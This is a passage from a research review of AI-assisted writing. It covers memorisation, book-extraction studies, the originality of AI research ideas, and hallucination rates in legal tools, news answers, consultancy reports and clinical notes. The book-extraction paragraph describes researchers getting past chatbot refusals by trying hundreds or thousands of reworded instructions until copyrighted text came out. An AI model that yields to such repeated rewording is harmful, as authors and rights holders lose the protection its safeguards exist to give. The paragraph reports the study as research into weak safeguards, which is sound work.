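Models can also repeat text they have memorised. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested models from four developers on ordinary requests, such as writing a travel blog post. The researchers searched the output for strings of at least 50 characters, or roughly eight to ten words, that also appeared in a large collection of web pages. Depending on the model, these matches made up 7% to 15% of the output. For people doing similar tasks, the median share was zero.

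Explanatory writing had at least three times as much overlap as creative writing, and encyclopaedia-style articles averaged over 27%. That is a concern for academic writing, which is mostly explanatory. However, many of the matches were common phrases. Only about 2.5% of the outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% had a match of 1,000 characters.

Aerni and colleagues tested whether the overlap came from memory or chance by asking for news articles about events before and after each model's training cutoff. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, so memory explains part of it. Asking the models to be creative reduced the average overlap, but they still occasionally produced very long matches. Some human reviewers on the film website IMDb also plagiarised, heavily enough to push the average overlap for human-written reviews above 7%.

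Eight or ten matching words are too few to prove that a model memorised a passage. The usual standard is about 37 words, according to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026). Some models can reproduce whole books.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models that anyone can download. They gave each model 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a book and calculated how likely it was to continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the probabilities of each token:

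*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

If a model gave every correct token a 90% chance, *P* would be only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if *P* was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. A model is very unlikely to predict 50 tokens in a row that well unless it has memorised them.

Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. It wrote out nearly all the rest of the Harry Potter book when given only the opening words.

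Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text, but they don't always work. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four chatbots the start of a book and asked them to continue it word for word. From the same Harry Potter book, they recovered 76.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% with Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first, but it produced 95.8% after they tried 258 scrambled versions of the instruction. GPT-4.1 needed 5,179 versions and stopped after the first chapter, at 4.0%. Most of their experiments on 11 copyrighted books recovered no more than 10% of the book.

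Another 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reports that models can reproduce up to 85–90% of a book after extra training on other books. Cooper, who co-wrote both studies above, argues that this figure is invalid. It counts matches as short as five words, and it pools 100 attempts at every excerpt, so the models wrote about 100 times as much text as the book contains. The prompts also included detailed summaries of each excerpt, often with exact phrases from the book. The paper does report some genuine copying, including passages hundreds of words long. But it has no control test, such as one on a book the models could not have seen, so nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% came from chance matches.

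All these book experiments tried to make models copy, which few authors try to do. Two studies are closer to ordinary writing. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had GPT models, including GPT-6-sol, write research papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. Outside the abstract, the generated papers shared almost no 13-word runs with the real papers, and the longest matches were entries in reference lists. *StoryScope* (2026) compared stories by five recent models with human stories and flagged 0.70% of 50,672 comparisons for a shared 13-word run. Both studies compared each output with only one source, so they would have missed copying from anywhere else.

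Developers can also reduce memorisation during training. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model trained with selected tokens left out of the training signal, so that it could not learn long passages without gaps. The model's recall of exact text stayed at baseline however often a passage appeared in training.

### Are AI research ideas new?

Experts have rated AI research ideas as more novel than those of other experts. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si and colleagues (2024) asked 79 researchers in language technology to review ideas without knowing their source. Experts wrote 49 of the ideas, an AI system wrote another 49, and a human expert picked a further 49 from the system's output. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that, on a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84.

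The AI ideas went through more selection than typical chatbot answers, though. The system, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The experts' ideas were not picked from thousands of candidates in this way.

In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. They assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics and did not allow substantial changes to the method. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

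| Average score, from 1 to 10 | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure, and their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. They ended up slightly lower, but with only 43 projects, the remaining differences could be due to chance, so the result doesn't show that AI ideas are less novel than those of experts. However, the experiment shows that a novelty score for a proposal is unreliable, because an idea can seem newer on paper than it does once someone has tried it.

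Reviewers may also fail to recognise an old idea. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, told 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents contained plagiarism and to look for the sources. Of the 50 documents, 36 were proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with a slightly cheaper version of Si's system. Four were examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole machine-learning papers.

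The experts scored each document from 1 (completely new) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors whether they agreed. The authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). Including cases where the authors could not be reached raises the share to 36%. The experts rated only two documents as completely new.

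One of the 12 was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a proposal that Si and colleagues had published as an example. It describes a way to estimate the uncertainty of a model's answers, and every part of its method corresponds to part of a 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues. For example, the proposal's "resonance graph" is Lin and colleagues' "weighted adjacency matrix". The reviewers in the original study had not noticed the overlap.

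The 24% can't be compared with a rate for people, who also reinvent existing methods, because Gupta and Pruthi did not have the experts search human proposals for plagiarism. Experts who expect plagiarism are also more likely to see it, and in four cases the earlier papers' authors lowered the plagiarism score by at least two points. But the experts had limited time and may have missed some sources. The study is good evidence that AI proposals can present old methods as new, but not that they do so more often than human proposals.

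Turnitin did not find the source of any of the 12 documents. Gupta and Pruthi also had GPT-4o disguise published papers as new proposals. When they gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both the proposal and its source, each model recognised about 89% of the copies. When the models had to search for the source themselves, GPT-4o detected 69% and Claude 51%, which suggests that finding the earlier paper is harder than recognising the copying. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* says The AI Scientist runs a similar search and discards ideas that are too close to published work. Even so, three of the ten papers by The AI Scientist were among the 12 documents.

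ChatGPT has also outscored students on questions about the originality of research proposals. In *When ChatGPT Writes Your Research Proposal*, Eymann, Lachmann and Czernochowski (2025) asked ten graduate students and five separate instances of ChatGPT-4 to plan an experiment testing whether students' taste in music depends on their personality or on their pizza toppings. Two psychologists rated the proposals without knowing that ChatGPT had written some of them. ChatGPT's median overall score was 129 out of 130, and the students' was 105. The reported statistics imply that every ChatGPT proposal scored higher than every student's.

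The raters may have scored ChatGPT's proposals too highly because they were polished. In one proposal, blood samples would be collected but never used. In another, people would taste pizza toppings "without knowing the nutritional content", although they would easily recognise the toppings. The raters still judged these plans logical. The scenario was also fictional, so although the ideas impressed two psychologists, the scores don't show that the ideas were new to the field.

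### Can models only recombine what exists?

In 2026, AI models produced mathematical results that nobody had before. An early article, *Can artificial intelligence help for scientific writing?*, states that AI "cannot generate new ideas" but can organise and develop a researcher's ideas. The first claim is false if it means that a model cannot produce a new result.

In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, The Decoder reported. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős proposed that the maximum number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model proved that it can grow substantially faster, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

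In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the community that maintains Lean certified it the next day.

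Most proofs by people combine known techniques in a new way, and these proofs may do the same. If that makes a proof unoriginal even when it settles a 167-year-old question, then very little human research is original either.

These results show what the strongest systems can do, but not how often a model produces something new when asked for a literature review or a discussion section. Mathematicians can check whether a proof is correct and whether the problem was open, so a system can make many attempts and keep the one that works, but there is no such check for a discussion section. Also, a user who asks for a summary of the literature is asking for existing ideas.

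The plagiarism that Gupta and Pruthi found is therefore consistent with the proofs. The proposals they studied came from a much weaker model, and newer models may plagiarize less. But a model that can solve a famous problem could still present an old method under a new name when nobody checks.

### Better texts that are more alike

Texts can each improve while becoming more alike. Suppose four students write essays on the same question. Each makes one strong point, worth 3 marks, and two weak points, worth 1 mark each, and no two students share a point. A chatbot then suggests the same two points, worth 2 marks each, to all four students, who use them to replace their weak ones. Each essay's mark rises from 5 to 7, but the number of different points across the four essays falls from 12 to 6.

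| | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Marks for each essay | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 |
| Points that any two essays share | 0 | 2 |
| Different points across all four essays | 12 | 6 |

Every student gets a better mark, but the four essays together contain half as many different points. No student has a reason to stop using the chatbot, because their mark would drop back to 5.

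Doshi and Hauser (2024) found this pattern in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. They asked 293 people to write very short stories. One group worked alone, another could get one story idea from GPT-4, and a third up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Novelty ratings were 5.4% higher for the group with access to one idea than for the group working alone, and 8.1% higher for the group with access to five. Less creative writers gained the most.

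The stories written with AI ideas were also more similar to one another. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average similarity rose by 0.9 points with one idea and 0.7 with five. The unaided stories' scores covered a range of only about eight points, so the increase was about a tenth of that range. All the AI ideas came from the same model, which probably made the effect larger than it would be among people who use different tools in different ways.

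Other experiments had similar results. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. It reports effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People working with AI produced more creative work than people working alone (*g* = 0.27), but their ideas were much less diverse (*g* = −0.86). If scores follow a normal curve, the average person with AI would be more creative than about 61% of people without it, and the average set of AI-assisted ideas would be less diverse than about 80% of unaided sets. AI working alone was about as creative as people.

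Switching to another chatbot may not add much variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave open-ended requests to more than 70 models and found that different models often gave similar answers. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most of the answers compared time to a river or a weaver. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%. Some similarity is unavoidable because answers to the same question share a topic.

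The evidence on academic writing is more limited, but it supports the same conclusion. Gupta and Pruthi generated 500 ideas per topic and found 138 distinct ones, while the original system generated 4,000 and produced about 200. Generating eight times as many ideas yielded less than 50% more distinct ones.

They also compared the titles of AI proposals with those of human papers on the same topics. They mapped the titles by meaning and measured each group's average squared distance from its centre. The AI average was 0.76 times the human average, so the AI titles were about 13% closer to their centre in unsquared distance. However, this compares one AI system with many human authors, who would probably vary more as a group than any one of them alone.

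Eymann and colleagues found the same in a small experiment. The students proposed online surveys, food diaries and blood tests, and one suggested playing different music in two rooms and seeing which room people chose to stay in. ChatGPT's plans always had exactly five steps and ended with a statistical analysis. Each of its plans scored higher than any student's, but together they covered fewer methods than the students' plans did.

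### Does an original work need someone to answer for it?

Some writers think AI text cannot be original because AI cannot be held accountable for it. Shopovski argues that AI cannot take responsibility for what it writes, justify a choice of method or take part in peer review. On this view, recombined material alone does not meet the requirements of authorship and originality, and human authors must remain accountable for the work. Thorp's argument that ChatGPT's text breaks the *Science* licence also depends on the text's source rather than its content.

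The obvious reply is that having someone to ask about errors affects who is responsible for a text, not whether it is original. Suppose a researcher and a model each produced the same paper. If the researcher's paper contained a new result, so would the model's, even though readers would know whom to ask about errors only in the researcher's.

Eymann and colleagues note that some recent accounts of creativity also require intention and authenticity. If a model has neither, nothing it writes is creative under those accounts, whatever the text contains. That is a legitimate way to define the word, but experiments on AI text then can't test whether AI writing is creative.

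The reply seems right about novelty, but responsibility matters for plagiarism because plagiarism is about credit. Someone who submitted the "resonance graph" proposal under their own name would be presenting Lin and colleagues' method as their own, even if they had never read the 2023 paper and the proposal shared no sentence with it. The person who signs the proposal, rather than the model, will have to answer for that, so they have a reason to search for earlier work. Software is poor at finding disguised sources, so that search still depends largely on people who know the field.

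Whether a result is new and who deserves credit for it are separate questions, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". People can disagree about how much credit Alpöge deserves, but the theorem is new either way. Because a computer checked every step, readers don't have to trust Alpöge or Claude that the proof is correct. Most papers can't be checked that way, so readers need an author who can explain where the ideas and data came from.

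### Which kind of originality did the reviews' sources test?

The reviews' sources that tested originality mostly checked for copied wording. In Sallam's review, the only two records that measured originality used plagiarism software. Bašić and colleagues came close to testing whether their students' essays were alike by comparing them with one another, but this comparison would have missed the similarity between two essays that made the same argument in different words.

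Jeyaraman, Priya K and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT in Medical Education and Research*, mix different meanings of originality. They write that articles produced with ChatGPT may count as plagiarism because their authors did not write the content, which is a point about authorship. They then warn that ChatGPT may produce wording almost identical to published studies, and later that it may produce generic ideas. They ran no test of their own, but they cite an experiment in which reviewers mistook 32% of ChatGPT's abstracts for real ones, the same result that Gao and colleagues report. That result measures whether people can recognise AI text, not whether the text is original, and they leave out the plagiarism scores.

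Later reviews come closer to testing whether AI can produce new ideas. Salman et al. and Shopovski both cite Lozić and Štular's test of whether six AI tools could produce original content, but the tools date from 2023 and the study covered only the humanities.

Eymann and colleagues report that ChatGPT scored higher than the students on originality in the pizza experiment. Shopovski also cites this experiment, but describes its result on originality as "uncertain" and later uses it as an example of AI output that was not conceptually innovative. Eymann and colleagues did find that ChatGPT's proposals resembled one another, but this does not show that any single proposal lacked a new idea.

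## Do the same problems appear in legal, news, business and clinical writing?

The same faults appear in legal, news, business and clinical writing as in research writing, but the evidence on how often they occur varies widely between fields. In 2024, legal research tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of test questions. Clinicians who checked AI-written consultation notes found unsupported content in about 1.5% of sentences. The public evidence on consultancy and government reports consists mostly of embarrassing cases, which don't show how common the faults are.

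### Legal research tools that search real cases

The most careful measurement in law comes from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024). *Hallucination-Free?* tested three tools that retrieve legal documents before they answer: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. The researchers wrote or adapted 202 questions, registered them before the test so that they could not pick the ones the tools got wrong, and scored every answer by hand.

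They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They counted it as incomplete if the tool declined to respond or gave a correct statement without a source. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
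| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI only because it often failed to give a full answer. It searches articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, while the other two legal tools search cases and statutes. GPT-4, which had no database to search, was wrong 43% of the time, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025).

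Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court decided. It also stated that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI offered a real case by someone else when asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge.

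LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations". A link to a real but irrelevant case would satisfy that promise, so the company defined hallucination much more narrowly than the researchers did. Magesh and colleagues consider such citations potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to open and read the case to find the error.

The questions were harder than those a lawyer handles on an average day. Of the 202, 70 concerned differences between jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, and 22 contained a false premise. However, the tools also hallucinated on general questions, such as those from bar exam courses. A fourth rater independently scored 48 of the answers and agreed with the original label 85% of the time, so the exact percentages depend somewhat on judgement. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test.

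Newer tests suggest that the problem persists. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 US states. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering "yes" every time would have been right about half the time. Westlaw's tool reported 596 provisions that, according to the answer key, did not exist. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions that did exist.

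The answer key, compiled by attorneys at the US Department of Labor, also had errors. The attorneys had missed programmes or authorising laws for self-employment assistance in five states. When the researchers corrected for such omissions, the accuracy of their own tool, STARA, rose from 83% to 92%. They made the correction only for STARA, so the commercial tools' scores may be too low. They also had to shorten the background they gave Westlaw's tool, which accepts only 300 characters.

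Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, compared eight systems that each paired a search method with a language model, using 317 questions on the European Union's data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. The best system, which used GPT-5, made at least one unsupported claim in 20% of its data protection answers and 8% of its civil code answers, although only 1.5% and 1.2% of its individual claims were unsupported. Its data protection answers contained about 18 claims each, so even a low error rate per claim affected many answers. Two systems built on a small Llama model made unsupported claims in nearly half their answers on one of the two subjects.

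Das and colleagues also report how many answers contradicted the law outright, but those figures look unreliable. For the best system on the civil code, they report that 16.6% of answers contradicted the law but only 8.3% had any unsupported claim, even though every answer that contradicts the law should also count as having an unsupported claim.

Results for invented citations are mixed too. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the rate did not fall steadily over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 invented legal citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. This fits the earlier evidence that progress on general literature reviews doesn't automatically carry over to requests for a source on one narrow point.

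### What a list of 2,334 court cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and lecturer in Paris, keeps the best-known database of legal failures, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, though Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database misses invented cases that nobody notices or that the judge ignores.

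Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The United States is especially well covered because its court records are easier to get. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) put the total at about 712 in late December 2025. By 23 November 2026, it had reached 2,334.

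The number of cases now appears to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 so far from the fourth, and attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. This is plausible, but many cases enter the database late. It now holds 944 cases from before 2026, but held only about 712 at the end of 2025, so roughly a quarter of the 944 were added later. If cases from the third quarter of 2026 are added as slowly, that quarter's total could still overtake the first quarter's.

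The database also can't show what share of court filings contain invented material, because nobody has counted the filings that lawyers wrote with AI. Charlotin started it to find out whether hallucinations were an issue, and has concluded, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered".

The most famous entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. In 2023, the claimant's lawyers in New York filed a document citing at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Charlotin's entry also lists seven misrepresentations of case law and a false quotation.

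Later failures have involved tools that search. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) includes an extract from a November 2026 Guardian report that a senior prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI response during an internet search. *Commit or Abstain?* describes a US federal case from October in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. These cases are consistent with the test results, but they don't show which tools fail most often. Afane and colleagues attribute most of the invented citations in court to general chatbots, which far more people can use.

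### News: answers from chatbots and quotations in print

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. For the study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The criteria included accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, and context. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%.

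The 45% can include true answers that failed for poor sourcing, so it is not a rate of false answers. It also applies to chatbot answers that the public reads without an editor checking them. An article that a reporter drafts with AI and an editor reviews should have fewer errors, but this study can't show how many fewer.

The documented failures in published journalism often involve quotations. A reporter who covered AI lost their job in early 2026 after publishing invented quotes in a story about an AI agent, according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026). Axios also reports that the New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotes in *The Future of Truth*, a book on how AI reshapes reality.

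In journalism, the closest equivalent to a fabricated reference is an invented quotation. It names a source, looks checkable and may sound like something the person would say. Sometimes the person is invented too. In June 2026, Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote on Techdirt that the site News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent "experts" from the group in two months. Richman blames AI or deliberate fabrication, but readers can't tell which from the articles alone.

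### Consultancy and government reports

Deloitte's report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations is the clearest example from business, because Deloitte repaid the final instalment of the contract. The report, on a system that penalises welfare recipients, cost about A$440,000. It cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment. In October 2025, the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

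A month later, journalists in Canada found citations to nonexistent papers in a health workforce plan that Deloitte had written for Newfoundland and Labrador for nearly C$1.6 million. Deloitte said it would correct the citations but stood by its recommendations.

Other firms and governments have had similar trouble. In June 2026, Hale reported in TechRadar's *A major KPMG report on AI* that a document about AI from the consultancy KPMG was full of hallucinations. The article also included a warning from GPTZero that citation hallucinations were rising. The same month, Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, described five cases in which AI-generated text or citations had ended up in official or quasi-official documents.

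These cases don't show how common the problem is. Clients keep many consultancy reports private, so outsiders can check only those that become public. The public cases also overrepresent invented references, because anyone can look those up. A wrong market estimate or a misread interview would be much harder for an outsider to spot.

It is also hard to judge how much a false reference matters in these reports. The Australian department's response implies that the recommendations did not depend on the faulty sources. That may be true, but then it is unclear what the citations were for. If the recommendations did depend on them, someone would have to check whether the new evidence leads to the same advice, not just replace the references.

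### Where the claim about 40% of discharge summaries comes from

A discharge summary tells a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital and what should happen next. The Newcastle team's umbrella review, *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, repeats an estimate that 40% of AI-written discharge summaries contain hallucinations. It cites *Benefits, limits, and risks of ChatGPT in medicine* (Tangsrivimol, Darzidehkalani and colleagues, 2025), which says "studies reveal" this figure but cites only one experiment for it.

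*Large language models can support generation of standardized discharge summaries* (Schwieger, Angst and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at one psychiatric hospital. ChatGPT-4 wrote 20 summaries from doctors' notes. Eight specialists rated these and the summaries that trainee psychiatrists had written for the same patients, without knowing which was which.

The 40% is therefore eight of the 20 summaries. With a sample that small, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 61%, even for the same model, prompt and hospital. The specialists considered 37.5% of the hallucinations highly relevant to the patient's care, which would be three of the eight. They also found minor mistakes in 30% of ChatGPT's summaries and 10% of the doctors'. The abstract gives no hallucination rate for the doctors, so we can't compare ChatGPT's 40% with theirs.

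The result was stated more broadly each time it was repeated. It came from 20 psychiatric summaries written by one model, but it was repeated first as what "studies reveal" about AI-generated summaries, and then as an estimate for AI in general.

The hallucination rate looks far lower in a larger study, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*. Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes of medical consultations. They found hallucinations in 191 sentences (1.47%) and classed 84 of those as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The notes also left out 3.45% of the sentences in the consultation transcripts, though they considered only about a sixth of these omissions major.

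Much of the gap between 40% and 1.47% arises because the first is a rate per note and the second is a rate per sentence. If each sentence has an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, a 30-sentence note has about a 36% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9853³⁰), so the two results could describe similar performance. A hospital can use the rate per note to estimate how many notes need correcting, while the rate per sentence is more useful for comparing notes of different lengths.

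Comparisons with doctors have had mixed results. Schwieger's specialists preferred the human summaries in 16 of the 20 cases. In *Transforming healthcare documentation*, an earlier feasibility study, general practitioners found no significant difference in quality between ChatGPT's summaries and a junior doctor's. However, the patients in this study were imaginary, and their short case descriptions lacked the repeated entries and earlier admissions that make real records hard to summarize.

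A study at the University of California, San Francisco compared summaries by AI and by doctors, using real records from 100 hospital stays and 22 experienced doctors as reviewers. Healthcare Innovation (2025) called the summaries "comparable" in its headline. Their overall quality was comparable, but the AI summaries contained more errors, about 2.9 per summary compared with 1.8 for the doctors. They were also more concise and less complete. An overall quality score can therefore hide a difference in accuracy, as polished writing hid the omissions in GPT-3.5's trial abstracts.

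### Who notices an error, and what it costs

The four fields differ in what people count as an error and in who has a reason to look for it.

| Field | What counted as an error | Who can notice it | What a missed error can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | A false statement, or a source that does not support it | Opposing lawyers and judges | Fines, legal fees, a professional career |
| News | A significant problem with accuracy, sourcing, opinion or context | Editors, readers and the people quoted | A reporter's job, the outlet's reputation |
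| Consultancy and government | Usually an invented source or quotation | Clients, academics and journalists | A corrected report, part of the fee |
| Clinical notes | Content the record does not support, or a missing fact | The doctor who signs, and later clinicians | The wrong treatment |

Court filings probably produce the most documented AI errors because an opposing lawyer gains from finding a false citation and the judge may describe it in a public decision. Clinical notes are confidential, and the next doctor usually has no reason to compare them with the original record. Thousands of cases are known in law and only a handful in other fields, but given these differences, that is weak evidence that lawyers use AI less carefully.

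Court penalties vary widely. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. More recently, an Alabama court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 of the other side's fees and recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. Warnings don't always stop lawyers from citing invented cases. The Alabama Supreme Court imposed another sanction on a lawyer who promised not to do so again and then cited some "at the end of the very next sentence", according to Scientific American.

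Some lawyers who cite invented cases still win because they were right on the merits, Charlotin told AFP. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (AFP, 2026) also describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 but granted part of the lawyer's motion. Even so, the other side has to pay someone to search for cases that don't exist. A New York judge quoted in the same story also pointed to the harm to judges whose names appear on false opinions.

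In medicine, an error may harm a patient who never sees the document. If a summary adds a drug allergy the patient does not have, a later doctor may avoid the best treatment. If it leaves out a real allergy, the harm could be much greater. Studies of clinical notes therefore need to report the severity of errors as well as their number, as Asgari and colleagues did.

### Faster and better rated, but is it more accurate?

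There is good evidence that AI helps people write faster. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases and brief reports. Those with access to ChatGPT took 40% less time, and evaluators rated their work 18% higher in quality. The experiment provides strong evidence about speed and perceived quality but almost none about errors, because the tasks did not demand much factual precision and the evaluators judged the writing as a whole without checking individual facts.

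*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports a field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. GPT-4 made the consultants faster and improved their work on a set of tasks suited to it. On the one task that tested accuracy, a business problem chosen to be beyond GPT-4, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. Current models are far ahead of GPT-4 and could probably solve that problem. But the same tool can still improve one piece of work and make another less accurate, and users can't always tell in advance which will happen.

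Studies of clinical writing report similar gains in speed but provide less evidence on accuracy. *ChatGPT-4 generates orthopedic discharge documents faster than humans maintaining comparable quality* (Rosenberg, Magnéli and colleagues, 2024) tested only six cases. *Leveraging artificial intelligence in neurosurgery* found that ChatGPT produced discharge summaries and operative reports faster than speech recognition software, and described the results as nearly perfect.

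Drafting is only part of the work, though. In their abstract, Tangsrivimol and colleagues claim a 70% cut in administrative time for discharge summaries, but later in the paper they call the benefits "more modest than initially suggested". Schwieger's specialists judged whether each summary would need little correction, and gave favourable ratings to 67% of the doctors' summaries but only 22% of ChatGPT's. Nobody timed the corrections, but these expectations suggest that correcting ChatGPT's summaries would take up some of the time saved in drafting.

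The same trade-off applies outside medicine. A lawyer who must read every cited case, or a reporter who must call every source, may save little time by having AI write the first draft. According to Axios, checking can use up the hours the tools save, and people with growing workloads will start to cut corners. In a March 2026 paper cited by Axios, service workers neglected to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. An employer who measures only speed could therefore record higher productivity while mistakes increase.

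## How far do the findings apply to other models and tasks?

The reviews' explanations of why language models make mistakes apply widely, but their percentages apply only to cases much like the ones researchers tested. For example, *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports very different hallucination rates for OpenAI's GPT-5 models working without web search. The rate was as low as about 1% on LongFact, which tests well-documented topics. On the HalluHard benchmark, which includes many obscure topics and requires citations, GPT-5-thinking hallucinated in 65% of cases.

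Readers can apply a published error rate to a new case only if the model and version, access to search, task, subject and language are similar, and the definition of an error and the amount of human checking match. The most useful evidence comes from comparisons that change one of these conditions and keep the others nearly constant.

### The model, its version and its settings

A newer version of a model is usually more accurate, but not at everything. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on the same sets of questions. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro when the models could search, and 35% fewer when they answered from memory. But when the models had to write from a supplied document, 69% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses were acceptable, compared with 74% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Google's researchers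 ran these tests and used Gemini models for much of the grading, though a mixed panel of graders ranked the models the same way on the memory questions.

A model's settings can matter as much as its version. Fan and colleagues varied how much reasoning two models did before answering legal questions. GPT-5.2 hallucinated 46% of its claims with no reasoning and 26% with the most, while Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting. Three of the 18 studies in Shopovski's review named their tool only as "ChatGPT", so readers can't match those studies to a current model.

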